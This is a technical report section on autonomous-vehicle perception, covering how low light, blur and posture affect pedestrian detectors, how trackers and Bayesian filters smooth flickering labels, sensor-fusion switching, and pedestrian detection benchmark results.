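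Posture matters because a network learns mostly from the postures that are common in its training images, and on roads these are standing and walking. Khandal and Vidyarthi (2021) provide some indirect evidence in *Exploring Credibility Scoring Metrics of Perception Systems for Autonomous Driving*. They tested YOLOv3, an older single-frame detector, on driving images with fog simulated by blurring. Average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.856 in light fog to 0.406 in heavy fog, and for seated people it fell from 0.882 to 0.085. Seated people were rare in the data, so their steeper fall could reflect a lack of examples as much as the posture itself.

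Unexpected movement can affect the scores only if the system uses more than one frame. A network that combines frames could learn, for example, that bicycles usually move faster than pedestrians. It might then give a skateboarder moving at cycling speed a higher bicycle score than it would from any single image. This is plausible, but none of the experiments described here tested it. The Tempe car's forecasts relied on expected movement, but the published investigation doesn't show whether the car's classifier did too.

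A result from Feng and Zhou suggests that detectors don't always depend much on earlier frames. When they erased a detector's memory before every frame, its average precision, on a scale up to 100, fell by only 1.1 points in dark recordings and 1.4 points in bright ones. The detector used an event camera, which records changes in brightness, so its input contained some information about movement even without the memory.

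### Experiments with darkness and blur

Comparing day and night recordings can be misleading because the recordings show different scenes. In Feng and Zhou's recordings, a detector using an ordinary camera had an average precision of 23.0 for people in both low and good light, but this is very unlikely to mean that darkness made no difference.

Feng and Zhou avoided this problem by darkening the same recordings. They took six of the brighter driving sequences, reduced the light by up to seven stops, added photon and readout noise, and amplified the result by up to 16 times, which makes up for four stops. They then ran YOLOv8x, a single-frame detector they had trained on other sequences from the same collection. Up to three stops, it kept 87% of its original average precision of 40.3. It kept 36% at six stops and 18% at seven. The simulation added no motion blur, so the losses come from reduced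 light alone.

The real night recordings were about 6.7 stops darker than the well-lit ones, yet the detector kept 54% of its well-lit score on them, more than the simulation would suggest. Feng and Zhou think the real camera could expose for longer than their simulated one, and that lamps and headlights made some objects visible. The simulation therefore shows the shape of the decline (gentle at first, then steep once the gain reaches its limit) more reliably than its exact size.

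Not every test labelled "low light" is this severe. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of how well detectors find people in aerial images, darkens its images by 1.6, 2.9 and 4.5 stops. The darkest level, which it describes as dim dusk, keeps about a twentieth of the original light, while 6.7 stops leave about a hundredth. Blur levels vary even more. The strongest blur in *AegisBench* covers 100 pixels in its largest images, which is longer than most of the people in them, whereas the smears calculated above cover one to six pixels. *AegisBench* also shows that the loss of contrast doesn't predict how many detections are lost. Artificial smoke and dust reduced contrast almost equally, but one detector still found 39% of people in the smoke and only 6% in the dust.

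Feng and Zhou did not run an experiment on blur like the one on darkening, but they compared objects by their speed in the image. Among medium-sized objects in low light, the camera detector found 43% of those that barely moved and 19% of those that moved more than 20 pixels per frame. Blur from long exposures could explain this. However, in good light, where exposures should have been shorter, the share detected fell even further, from about 77% to 11%. The fastest group in good light contained only 114 objects, and objects that cross the image quickly are often close to the car and partly outside the picture. Blur probably accounts for only part of the difference.

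3D detectors also score lower in tests under these conditions. *DriveFlow* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested BEVFormer-tiny, which estimates 3D boxes from several cameras and also uses earlier frames. Its mean average precision was 16.1 in simulated low light, 20.8 with motion blur and 24.3 with changed brightness. The table has no score for unaltered images, so the total loss is unclear. On real recordings, BEVDet4D, another detector that uses earlier frames, scored 19.4 at night and 32.4 in rain, although its training data included night scenes but no rain. The two sets again show different places and traffic, but the result suggests that using earlier frames does not remove the difficulty of driving at night.

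None of these accuracy tests counts label changes, because average precision doesn't distinguish relabelled pedestrians from missed ones. Feng and Zhou's figures for the share of objects found have the same limitation, since an object counts as found only if the system gives it the right class.

A few studies compare outputs between similar images. For *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made a sequence of more than 30 slightly altered copies of each of a set of ordinary photographs. Some sequences added faint noise, including photon noise, and others gradually changed the brightness or motion blur. For each type of change, they calculated how often a classifier's label changed between neighbouring copies or, for noise, between the original and a copy. Their most striking example came from gradually resizing the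 image, with no change in light or blur, which changed ResNet-18's label in 15.6% of neighbouring pairs. Larger networks changed labels less often. Averaged across all types of change, ResNet-50 changed labels 58.0% as often as AlexNet, an old network, and the much larger ResNeXt-101 did so 43.2% as often.

Khandal and Vidyarthi applied the same idea to YOLOv3 on driving images. The flip rate was 0.4% with noise, 18.35% with blur and 18.42% with both. If these figures are right, blur causes far more label changes than noise. Noise still increased the detector's overall error from 14% to 25%, almost as much as blur did. This could be because noise mostly made the detector miss objects or detect false ones, while blur mostly made it change objects' labels.

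The evidence for that explanation is weak. The study is a short workshop paper with no clear explanation of how objects were matched between images or how missed ones were treated. Its blur was even in all directions, whereas movement smears an image in one direction. One pedestrian in the paper is labeled "cyclist" with a confidence of only 0.12, so some of the label changes may involve detections that a car's confidence threshold would remove.

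In *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Tung, Goel and colleagues (2022) measured how consistent detectors were between frames of real video. Consistency ranged from 83.2% to 97.1%, depending on the detector and the video. They name sensor noise and changes in lighting as causes of inconsistency. Compressing or sharpening the images raised consistency by up to 5.1%, which fits that explanation, since compression can remove fine noise. But these results don't show how consistency changes as a scene gets darker.

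A search of the literature found no study that relates the flip rate to the light level. To measure this relationship, researchers could use Feng and Zhou's darkened sequences, follow each person through the video, and record the label and margin at every stop of darkening. They would have to count missed detections separately, since these can lower the flip rate and would be most common at the darkest levels.

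### How other sensors cope in the dark

Event cameras need light, but they work better than ordinary cameras when there is little of it. Each pixel responds independently, and only when its brightness changes by a certain proportion. A moving person can therefore produce a signal in dim scenes as well as bright ones, without the blur of a long exposure. Feng and Zhou's recordings came from an event camera and an ordinary camera that shared an optical path. In low light, the best event detector found 69% of people and the ordinary camera's detector found 38%. For people who appeared small in the image, the figures were 30% and 3%.

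The comparison may favour the event camera somewhat. In poor light, the annotators marked objects on images reconstructed from the event data, so they could have overlooked people who were visible only in the ordinary camera's images. The 0.3 confidence threshold also disadvantaged the ordinary detector, which gave its correct detections scores that were too low.

Event cameras have their own problem with noise. In another simulation, Feng and Zhou removed 70% of the events, which lowered the detector's average precision by 12.8 points. Adding light noise alone lowered it by 4.3 points, but doing both lowered it by 28.8. A dark scene can likewise produce few real events and many false ones.

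Thermal cameras record heat from people and objects, so they work without visible light. But their images still contain noise, and they blur when the camera moves. *WiSE-OD* (2025) therefore tests infrared detectors with artificial photon noise and motion blur. One of its two datasets consists of surveillance images with annotated pedestrians. Thermal cameras also rely on temperature differences, so a person can be hard to distinguish from a warm road on a summer evening.

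Radar doesn't need light either, but it gives a coarse picture. At 100 metres, a radar that can separate directions one degree apart can only distinguish objects that are at least about 1.7 metres apart, so it can't show a person and a bicycle as two shapes. Radar directly measures how fast an object approaches or recedes. But a person who walks straight across the road does neither, so once the system subtracts the car's own speed, the person looks much like a stationary object.

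Lidar works in the dark, as it did in Tempe, but distance limits it. Suppose its laser beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically. A person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide would then return about 87 laser points at 20 metres, 22 at 40 metres and 5 at 80 metres, if every beam that hit them returned a signal. In the stability tests of 3D detectors described earlier, the output became steadier as the number of laser points increased, up to about 125. With these beam spacings, a person more than 17 metres away would have fewer points than that, day or night.

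Lidar systems can collect more points by merging several scans, but this smears moving objects, as a long exposure does. One detector in those tests merged 16 scans. At ten scans a second, these span 1.5 seconds. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 2.1 metres in that time, so the merged points form a trail slightly longer than a bicycle. If the system also records the age of each point, the network can learn to tell a trail from a solid object, but none of these studies tested whether such trails cause relabelling.

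## How trackers smooth labels, and what smoothing costs

A tracker can hide many of these fluctuations by keeping the same label through a few misclassified frames. But this also makes it slower to switch to the correct label after a run of wrong ones.

### Three methods on the same ten frames

Suppose a person steps into the road and a detector records ten frames, a tenth of a second apart. Its label changes five times: vehicle, vehicle, other, vehicle, pedestrian, pedestrian, pedestrian, other, pedestrian, pedestrian. Here "other" means an object the detector can't classify.

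The simplest remedy is a majority vote. After each frame, the tracker outputs the most frequent label of the last five frames, and keeps its current label if there is a tie. In frame 6, "vehicle" and "pedestrian" have two votes each, so the output is still "vehicle". In frame 7, a "vehicle" vote drops out and a third "pedestrian" vote comes in, so the output changes to "pedestrian".

With hysteresis, a tracker needs more evidence to change a label than to keep it. For example, it might keep its label until another one appears in at least four of the last five frames. In this sequence, "pedestrian" first meets that threshold in frame 9.

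A Bayesian filter keeps a probability for each class instead of a single label. It needs a confusion matrix, a table of how often the detector gives each label to each kind of object. In this invented matrix, every object is really either a vehicle or a pedestrian:

| True class | Labelled "vehicle" | Labelled "other" | Labelled "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Pedestrian | 20% | 30% | 50% |

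The filter also allows a 1% chance per frame that the true class has changed, for instance because the track has jumped to another object. If *p* is the probability of "pedestrian" after one frame, then before the next label arrives it is

*p*′ = 0.99*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)

The new label then changes the odds:

new odds = *p*′ / (1 − *p*′) × P(label | pedestrian) / P(label | vehicle)

After frame 5, *p* is 21.0%, so *p*′ is 21.6% and the odds are 0.276 to 1. In frame 6, the detector outputs "pedestrian", a label it gives to pedestrians five times as often as to vehicles. The odds rise to 1.38 to 1, a probability of 58%, and the filter's output changes to "pedestrian".

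| Frame | Detector | Five-frame vote | Hysteresis | Filter: probability of pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | vehicle | vehicle | vehicle | 22% |
| 2 | vehicle | vehicle | vehicle | 8% |
| 3 | other | vehicle | vehicle | 12% |
| 4 | vehicle | vehicle | vehicle | 4% |
| 5 | pedestrian | vehicle | vehicle | 21% |
| 6 | pedestrian | vehicle | vehicle | 58% |
| 7 | pedestrian | pedestrian | vehicle | 87% |
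| 8 | other | pedestrian | vehicle | 91% |
| 9 | pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian | 98% |
| 10 | pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian | 99% |

All three methods reduce the five label changes to one, but none improves accuracy. The filter is right in five frames, the same as the unsmoothed detector, while the vote is right in four and hysteresis in two.

The filter switches earliest here because the invented matrix makes a "pedestrian" label strong evidence. A real matrix comes from test data, and one based on daytime data could be badly wrong at night.

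With the 1% allowance for a change of class, the filter needs three "pedestrian" labels to switch after 20 "vehicle" labels in a row. Without the allowance, it would need 16, which would take 1.6 seconds.

The filter can also update its label estimate using frames without a detection. *Object-based World Modeling in Semi-Static Environments with Dependent Dirichlet-Process Mixtures* (2015), a robotics paper, combines a confusion matrix with a miss probability that depends on the object's properties. If a detector misses pedestrians in 20% of frames and vehicles in 5%, each frame without a detection multiplies the odds of "pedestrian" over "vehicle" by four.

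Apollo, an open-source driving platform, uses a more elaborate version of this method. According to Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception*, its lidar tracker combines the network's class probabilities with a confusion matrix and the probability of each change of class, which the developers estimated from many recorded tracks. The Viterbi algorithm then finds the most probable sequence of classes for the whole track. To save computation, it keeps only the best sequence ending in each class at each frame.

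With the invented numbers above, the most probable sequence after ten frames is "pedestrian" in every frame. It is about 3.5 times as probable as "vehicle" for four frames followed by "pedestrian" for six. The tracker can therefore correct the early labels in its records, but by then the planner has already acted on them.

### Measured gains

The traffic-sign system that Mishra and colleagues built combines a vote with hysteresis. It locks a label that appears in at least three of the last five classifications if the label's average confidence is high enough. To replace a locked label, another label also needs three appearances, and its average confidence must exceed the locked label's by a set margin. "Unknown" can never replace a locked sign class, but a leading sign class needs only two appearances to replace "unknown".

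Locking cut the flip rate by more than two thirds and made the labels more accurate. The vote alone raised accuracy only from 64.75%, when the system used each classification on its own, to 65.17%. Adding locking to the vote raised it to 75.33%.

The gain didn't carry over to YOLO-TS, a detector designed for traffic signs. Adding the team's tracking, smoothing and filtering rules lowered accuracy from 72.90% to 66.98%. Smoothing was probably not the main cause, because a rule about small advertisements changed 13.4% of the detector's boxes to "unknown", and the tracker withheld another 7.4%, mostly weak detections on tracks it had not yet confirmed.

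Voting also discards information, because a frame's label counts the same whether its probability was 51% or 99%. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* compares voting with multiplying the class probabilities from up to four frames of the same animal. On one dataset, accuracy was 45.20% without smoothing, 48.76% with voting and 51.44% with multiplied probabilities. On another, the figures were 22.29%, 23.17% and 23.46%, so multiplying had almost no advantage over voting. The frames were a second apart, which gives an animal time to turn or step out from behind a bush, so frames a tenth of a second apart would add less information.

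Uchida, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) measured label changes directly in *WASABI*, but for lanes rather than road users. Their program, developed at the carmaker Sony Honda Mobility, cleans up a network's map of the lanes around a car. It cut the share of labels for lane-boundary type and colour that changed between consecutive frames by 30.2%, from 3.89% to 2.71%. The accuracy of these labels rose by less than two percentage points.

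The program includes a ten-frame vote, but uses it to decide whether two lanes connect. It accepts a connection if the connection's score passes a threshold in at least five of the last ten frames. The share of connections that appeared or disappeared between frames fell from 0.365% to 0.134%.

Tracking explains little of either improvement. When the team switched it off, including the vote, the boundary labels changed 2.78% of the time and the connections 0.142%, only slightly more than with the full program. Most of the improvement must have come from steps that work within a single frame, such as removing duplicate lanes. This test may understate how much tracking helps, because those other steps can compensate when it is missing. The results come from 16 of the company's own recordings and its own network, so outsiders can't easily check them.

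### The cost in time and distance

If a detector labels a person wrongly for a while and then correctly, a majority vote over the last five frames changes only after three correct frames. At 10 frames a second, the third correct frame arrives 0.3 seconds after the last wrong one, and a car at 45 mph travels 6 metres in that time.

Voting over more frames corrects more errors but takes longer. The last column of this table assumes two classes, a detector that is right in 70% of frames, and independent errors.

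| Frames in the vote | Correct frames needed | Time | Distance at 45 mph | Vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 s | 2 m | 70% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.3 s | 6 m | 84% |
| 11 | 6 | 0.6 s | 12 m | 92% |
| 21 | 11 | 1.1 s | 22 m | 97% |

The times are minimums, because any further error delays the change. Voting also makes a bad detector's labels less accurate. If the detector labels only 40% of frames correctly, a five-frame vote is right 32% of the time and a 21-frame vote about 17%.

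A vote can label a new object from its first frame, so it need not cause any delay. But many trackers withhold new objects until they have detected them several times. Uchida and colleagues required three consecutive matches before a new lane appeared in the output. When they turned off tracking, which also removed this rule, the program output about 7,000 more correct lanes and only 29 more false ones, so the lanes suppressed by the wait were almost all real. The result may not apply to a detector that produces many brief false alarms, which the rule is meant to stop.

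Memory can also keep an object in the output too long after the detector has lost it, so Albireo, the system that Taherin and colleagues tested on dashcam video, restores a lost object for only two detector frames in a row. It does this only if the last real detection had a confidence of at least 0.5. A predicted box doesn't count as a new measurement, so the system's uncertainty about the object keeps growing.

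At the video's 5 frames a second, two frames span 0.4 seconds. If a person walking at 1.4 metres a second stopped just after the last detection, the predicted position would be off by 56 centimetres after two frames. After eight frames the error would be more than 2 metres, which helps explain why the longer windows lowered accuracy in trial runs.

With YOLO26x, the main detector in the tests, Albireo restored at least one object in 61% of the frames in which the detector ran. A few of the restored boxes may have been out of date, so the detector may not have missed a real object in every one of those frames. The full system reached an average precision of 0.617, compared with 0.609 for running the detector on every frame without memory. This gain is much smaller than the gain from restoring lost objects, because Albireo also skips about a fifth of frames to save energy, which lowers accuracy.

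*COVTrack++* (2026) handles the same problem more cautiously. It accepts a detection below the confidence threshold if the detection matches an object that the tracker had followed with high confidence. The restored object therefore has some support in the current image, unlike Albireo's predicted box. This works only if the detector produced at least a weak detection.

### When the same error repeats

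Neighbouring frames show the same person in the same clothes, from nearly the same angle and often behind the same parked car. If these conditions cause a wrong label in one frame, they will probably cause it in the next. The table of voting times and the Bayesian filter both assume that errors in different frames are independent.

A filter that treats each frame as fresh evidence soon becomes far too confident. With the confusion matrix above, each "vehicle" label multiplies the odds for "vehicle" by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. Without an allowance for a change of class, ten such labels in a row give

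3.5¹⁰ ≈ 276,000 to 1

If the ten frames contain only as much information as two independent ones, the odds against a pedestrian should be 3.5² = 12.25 to 1. The probability that the object is a pedestrian is then 7.5%, but the filter calculates it as less than one in 270,000. A planner might reasonably slow down for a 7.5% chance of a pedestrian in the road, but not for a chance that small.

*Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (2014) proposes a correction for robots that look at an object from several places. It mixes a model in which each observation is independent with one in which each depends on earlier ones. A new observation counts less the closer its viewpoint is to earlier ones.

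As a simplified example, suppose the label is an independent observation in 20% of frames and the detector repeats its last label in the other 80%. A pedestrian labelled "vehicle" then gets that label again with probability 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 = 0.84. For a real vehicle, the probability is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 = 0.94. Each repetition therefore multiplies the odds that the object is a vehicle by only 0.94/0.84 = 1.12, and ten "vehicle" labels in a row give odds of about 9.6 to 1.

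This correction helps only if the planner uses the probabilities and not just the winning label. After those ten frames, the corrected filter switches its output after nine "pedestrian" labels in a row, while the overconfident one switches after eight. But after the first "pedestrian" label, the corrected filter already gives that class a probability of 34%, compared with about 0.002% from the overconfident one.

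Averaging labels can't fix an error that lasts for most of a track. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) reports that, with a roadside lidar, the most frequent label in each track was right for 47 of 48 road users, although labels sometimes changed while the system was still estimating an object's size. The exception was a cyclist who rode straight toward the sensor. From the front, a cyclist is about as wide as a pedestrian, and the system labelled this one a pedestrian for most of the track.

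The study chose each label from the complete track, but a moving car has to act before the track is complete. The study also used only 48 tracks, so the true error rate could be several times higher than 1 in 48.

Detectors that combine several frames do part of the smoothing inside the network. They should change labels less often, because consecutive outputs share most of their input. If a detector merges five scans, two consecutive outputs share four of them. But consecutive outputs are then also more likely to repeat the same error, so the wrong labels that remain may last longer, and a filter after the detector should give each new label less weight. A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measures whether these detectors relabel road users less often than single-frame ones. The closest is the roadside study, which didn't compare the two types.

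Deliberate interference can also exploit a tracker's memory, since a false impression may outlast whatever caused it.

### Label changes that sensor fusion creates

If a car gives one sensor priority over another, its output can change even when each sensor's label is constant, as in the earlier example of the wheelchair user. Suppose the camera always labels an object "pedestrian" and the lidar always labels it "bicycle". If the car uses the camera's label whenever the camera's score is at least 0.35, and the lidar's label otherwise, the output changes each time the score crosses 0.35.

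| Frame | Camera | Lidar | Fused label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pedestrian, 0.38 | bicycle | pedestrian |
| 2 | pedestrian, 0.36 | bicycle | pedestrian |
| 3 | pedestrian, 0.33 | bicycle | bicycle |
| 4 | pedestrian, 0.37 | bicycle | pedestrian |
| 5 | pedestrian, 0.34 | bicycle | bicycle |
| 6 | pedestrian, 0.36 | bicycle | pedestrian |

The fused label changes four times in half a second. The camera's only fault is that its score hovers around the threshold. Alone, the camera would have missed the person in two frames, and the fusion rule turns these misses into label changes.

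An object's label can also change as it gets closer. Apollo outputs only radar results for distant objects, and combined lidar and radar results near the car. If the two outputs classify an approaching object differently, its label changes when it crosses from one range to the other. The first label change in the Tempe log coincided with a switch from radar to lidar.

Fusion also has to handle sensors that deliver their results at different times. Autoware has a merger that gives priority to the main detector and combines its output with whatever the other detectors have delivered. A merger that waited for every detector would add delay and would fail to combine the results if one detector stopped working. But without waiting, different detectors may contribute to an object's label from one frame to the next. The documentation doesn't report how often this changes a label.

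A Bayesian filter can reduce these switches by treating each sensor's label as evidence and interpreting it with that sensor's own confusion matrix. When the camera drops out for a frame, its earlier evidence still counts. Camera and lidar errors are probably less alike than two consecutive errors from the same camera, so a second sensor adds more information than a second frame. But both sensors have trouble with a distant or half-hidden person, so their errors aren't fully independent.

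A simpler fix is to add hysteresis to the priority rule. If the lidar takes over only after three weak camera frames in a row, the fused label in the example stays "pedestrian" throughout.

### Keeping the positions when the label changes

An object's past positions are still valid after its label changes, so a tracker has little reason to discard them, as the Uber car's tracker did in Tempe. A short calculation shows how much a tracker loses by discarding them.

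Suppose each position measurement has a typical error of 20 centimetres, independent from frame to frame, and the tracker estimates speed by fitting a straight line through the positions it has. At 10 frames a second, the typical error in the estimated speed is:

| Positions since the last reset | Time covered | Typical speed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 s | 2.8 m/s |
| 4 | 0.3 s | 0.9 m/s |
| 6 | 0.5 s | 0.5 m/s |
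| 11 | 1.0 s | 0.2 m/s |

A person walks at about 1.4 metres a second, so a tracker can't determine from two positions whether they are walking or standing still, or in which direction they are moving. It needs about half a second of history for a useful estimate. If the label changes every half second and each change erases the history, the tracker never has more than that half second.

A tracker may benefit from using an object's label. A pedestrian, unlike a truck, can stop or turn within a step, so a tracker should rely more on straight-line predictions for trucks. Small objects also return fewer laser points, so their measured positions are less certain. *CANMOT* (2026) therefore gives a Kalman filter separate noise settings for each class, for both the object's movement and the sensor's measurements.

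A wrong label would then select the wrong settings and make the estimated position and speed less accurate, even if every measurement were good. When the label changes, the tracker can keep its current estimate and use the new class's settings from the next frame on, so it doesn't need to erase the object's history. If the label is uncertain, the tracker can run two motion models side by side, as Autoware's does for pedestrians and bicycles.

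Keeping a track's history can cause harm if the track has switched from one object to another. The stored positions then belong to the previous object, and the estimated speed is wrong until enough new positions arrive. A sudden label change combined with a jump in position or size would be a good reason to discard the history. A label change alone is weak evidence of a switch, because labels often change while the object stays the same.

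### Braking for objects without a class

When a car is about to hit something solid, it matters little whether the system labels the object a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". A planner can therefore treat anything solid in the car's path as an obstacle and use the label only to refine its forecast of how the object will move.

Autoware has a data path that allows this. It sends obstacle laser points to its object detectors and also to an occupancy grid, a map of which patches of ground have something on them. A person whom every detector misses can still appear in the grid. But the grid shows only where an object is now. To brake for someone about to step into the lane, the car also needs their speed and direction, which is another reason to keep the position history regardless of the label.

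The main objection is that some apparent obstacles are harmless or don't exist. Steam, spray, drifting leaves and overhanging branches can return laser light. Braking hard for them can injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision. Some adaptive cruise control systems ignored any object they had never seen moving, because so many of those detections were errors.

Even a low error rate produces many false alarms at 10 frames a second. If one frame in 10,000 shows a false obstacle in the car's path, the system raises 3.6 false alarms an hour. If the system brakes only when it detects the obstacle in two consecutive frames, and errors are independent, false alarms fall to one in about 2,800 hours. But a cloud of steam can stay in front of the car for a second or more, so the real reduction would be far smaller. To filter out such errors, the system would have to wait longer or use another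 kind of sensor.

With a graded response, a car can brake gently while it gathers more evidence, rather than choosing between hard braking and none. Suppose a car travelling at 45 mph slows at 2 m/s² for half a second. If the obstacle is real and the car then brakes at a constant 7 m/s², it stops about 3 metres earlier than if it had stayed at 45 mph for that half second. If the alarm was false, the car has lost only about 2 mph.

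A separate program can also warn when the detector may have missed something. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes one built for the lidar detector CenterPoint. The program computes five statistics, such as the average and the maximum, for each of the detector's internal maps. A small network then uses the statistics from the last four frames to estimate whether the detector is currently missing at least one road user in a corridor extending 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to each side.

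The study defines a miss as a real object with no detection of a matching class within 3 metres. A pedestrian labelled as a bicycle can therefore count as a miss, which means the monitor could also respond to some wrong labels. The results don't show how many misses came from wrong labels.

The team tested the monitor on 6,019 frames from nuScenes, of which 918 contained at least one miss. The false-alarm rate is the share of frames without a miss in which the monitor raised an alarm.

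| Share of frames with a miss that the monitor flagged | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 50.2% |
| 90% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 75.9% |

Using several frames helped a little. A version that looked at only one frame had a false-alarm rate of 81.8% when it flagged 95% of the frames with a missed object. The detector's own confidence was a misleading warning sign. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, so at least one of them usually gets a high confidence score.

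At the 80% setting, the monitor would raise an alarm in about 55% of all frames, and about 22% of those alarms would be correct. Since 15% of all frames contained a miss, an alarm adds little information. The team recommends combining the monitor with other evidence and doesn't present it as a standalone safety mechanism. If every alarm triggered even gentle braking, the car would slow down for much of the drive.

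## How well detectors find pedestrians in recorded data

Trackers and monitors can correct only some of a detector's misses, so it matters how many pedestrians the detector itself finds. Researchers have tested this on hundreds of thousands of annotated people, and there is far more evidence on it than on label changes.

### Matching boxes and counting false alarms

Human annotators draw a box around each person in an image, and a program compares these boxes with the detector's. TU Delft runs the benchmark for EuroCity Persons, a collection of street images from 31 European cities. The benchmark counts a person as found if the two boxes share more than half of the area they cover together. If a person's box is 40 pixels wide and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 30 of the 50 pixels they span, or 60%, which is enough for the person to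 count as found. If it is 15 pixels too far, they share only 25 of 55, or 45%, and the detector gets two errors, a missed person and a false alarm. A second box on the same person is also a false alarm.

Both kinds of error depend on the confidence threshold. Suppose a detector searches 100 images that contain 50 pedestrians, with these invented results:

| Threshold | People found | Miss rate | False alarms | False alarms per image |
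|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 40% | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 20% | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 45 | 10% | 100 | 1 |

The usual summary is the log-average miss rate, the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine false-alarm rates between 0.01 and 1 per image. With only the three rates in the table, it would be

(0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.2, or 20%

These false-alarm rates are high for a car. At 10 frames a second, 0.01 false alarms per image means one every ten seconds, and 1 per image means ten every second. The score therefore measures a detector's raw output, before a tracker removes brief errors.

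Most published scores also cover only the "reasonable" subset, people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. A person 1.7 metres tall appears 50 pixels tall at 68 metres from a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels.

### What the score leaves out

The program scores each image separately, so the order of the misses doesn't affect the score. Suppose a person takes five seconds to cross the road and the detector misses them in 5 of 50 frames. If the misses are spread out, each gap lasts one frame, in which a car at 45 mph travels 2 metres, and the tracker can easily bridge it. If all five come in a row, the car travels 10 metres without detecting the person. That is harmless if the person has already reached the kerb, but it can be dangerous right before the last moment for braking, which in Tempe came 2.2 seconds before impact. The detector scores 90% in both cases, and it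 would also score 90% if it found nine people in every frame and never found a tenth person.

Another problem is that the standard score depends mainly on people who aren't in immediate danger. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) examined the validation images of CityPersons, which adds pedestrian boxes to the Cityscapes street scenes. They defined a person as near if they were clearly visible and at least 190 pixels tall. A person that tall in the image is about 22 metres away, the distance they calculated a car needs to brake from 30 kilometres an hour. Only 348 of 2,549 people met this definition, while 1,269 were clearly visible but farther away.

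The team trained four network designs 11 times each. Averaged over the 11 runs, the designs had log-average miss rates of 3.8% to 5.2% for near people and 9.0% to 12.4% for distant ones. The design with the second-best standard score came last when the team looked only at near people and ignored false alarms close to a real pedestrian.

At a very low threshold of 0.01, 37 of the 44 trained detectors found all 348 near people, and the other seven missed one each. But low thresholds produce many false alarms. When the team set each detector's threshold just low enough to miss as few near people as possible, even the best one produced 0.48 "ghost" detections (boxes nowhere near a pedestrian) per image, or almost five a second at 10 frames a second. The team also chose these thresholds on the same images it used for testing, which makes the results look better than they should. With only 348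 people in the sample, a detector that found all of them could still have a true miss rate of almost 1%. The networks date from 2022 or earlier, although the paper appeared online in 2025.

### Results on the main datasets

The next table gives leading results, all as log-average miss rates, from TU Delft's rankings, Feifel and colleagues, and *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020). TU Delft publishes two rankings for EuroCity Persons, which probably cover day and night images. The datasets define "small" and "largely hidden" somewhat differently.

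| Dataset | Detector | Reasonable subset | Small people | Largely hidden people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | Cascade R-CNN (Hasan and colleagues) | 2.5% | 9.9% | 31.0% |
| CityPersons | F2DNet (Feifel and colleagues) | 8.7% | not given | 32.6% |
| EuroCity, first ranking | SPNet (TU Delft) | 4.2% | 9.5% | 21.6% |
| EuroCity, second ranking | SPNet (TU Delft) | 6.6% | 11.9% | 23.1% |

The Caltech dataset contains about ten hours of video from Los Angeles. The survey *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* (2020) called performance on it close to saturated. That applies only to people who are easy to see, and even for them the best detector's miss rate was nearly three times the human rate of 0.88%. In *Too Far to See?* (2017), the best method had a miss rate of 1.88% for people near the camera and 41.85% for people far away. Caltech's training images also contain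 only 1,273 different people, who each appear about 11 times on average. Some of its annotations have little to do with traffic. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) cites a "person" walking in an enclosed corridor above the street.

The best entry in both EuroCity rankings dates from March 2020, and the newest, from January 2024, scored 12.1% on the reasonable subset. Teams choose whether to submit, so this doesn't show that detectors have stopped improving.

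Some newer studies use other measures. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) describes a small detector designed for crowds. It found 52.9% of people in CityPersons, up from 51.3% for the model it was based on, and 79.7% of its boxes were correct. The 52.9% was measured at a single threshold, so it isn't comparable with F2DNet's miss rate of 8.7%, which is averaged over nine false-alarm rates and leaves out small and largely hidden people.

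Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 people in EuroCity images, all more than 60 pixels tall. These are the shares that four of the detectors missed at different thresholds:

| Detector | Threshold 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| F2DNet | 3.6% | 11.4% | 20.1% | 39.5% |
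| YOLOv12-X | 5.5% | 18.9% | 27.5% | 51.3% |
| YOLOv12-S, further trained on pedestrians | 3.4% | 22.9% | 33.6% | 56.8% |

YOLOv12-X missed 27.5% of people at a confidence threshold of 0.5, but it had produced a lower-scoring box for four-fifths of those it missed. A tracker that accepts weak detections on established tracks could recover some of these people. It couldn't recover all of them, because a threshold of 0 also lets through boxes that are little more than guesses. The study doesn't report false alarms.

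Cascade R-CNN's lead may be partly due to its training. The version tested came from Hasan and colleagues, who trained some of their models on EuroCity images. If they trained this one on those images too, its training data resembled the test data. The study reports only that this version was trained on CityPersons.

### Day and night

In the EuroCity rankings, better detectors' miss rates rose less between the first set of images and the second. On the reasonable subset, SPNet's miss rate rose from 4.2% to 6.6%, while an ordinary Faster R-CNN's doubled from 10.1% to 20.1%. If the second ranking is for night images, darkness is probably the main cause of the increase, but the scenes differ too. When small and hidden people were included, SPNet's miss rate was slightly lower on the second set (13.1%) than on the first (13.9%).

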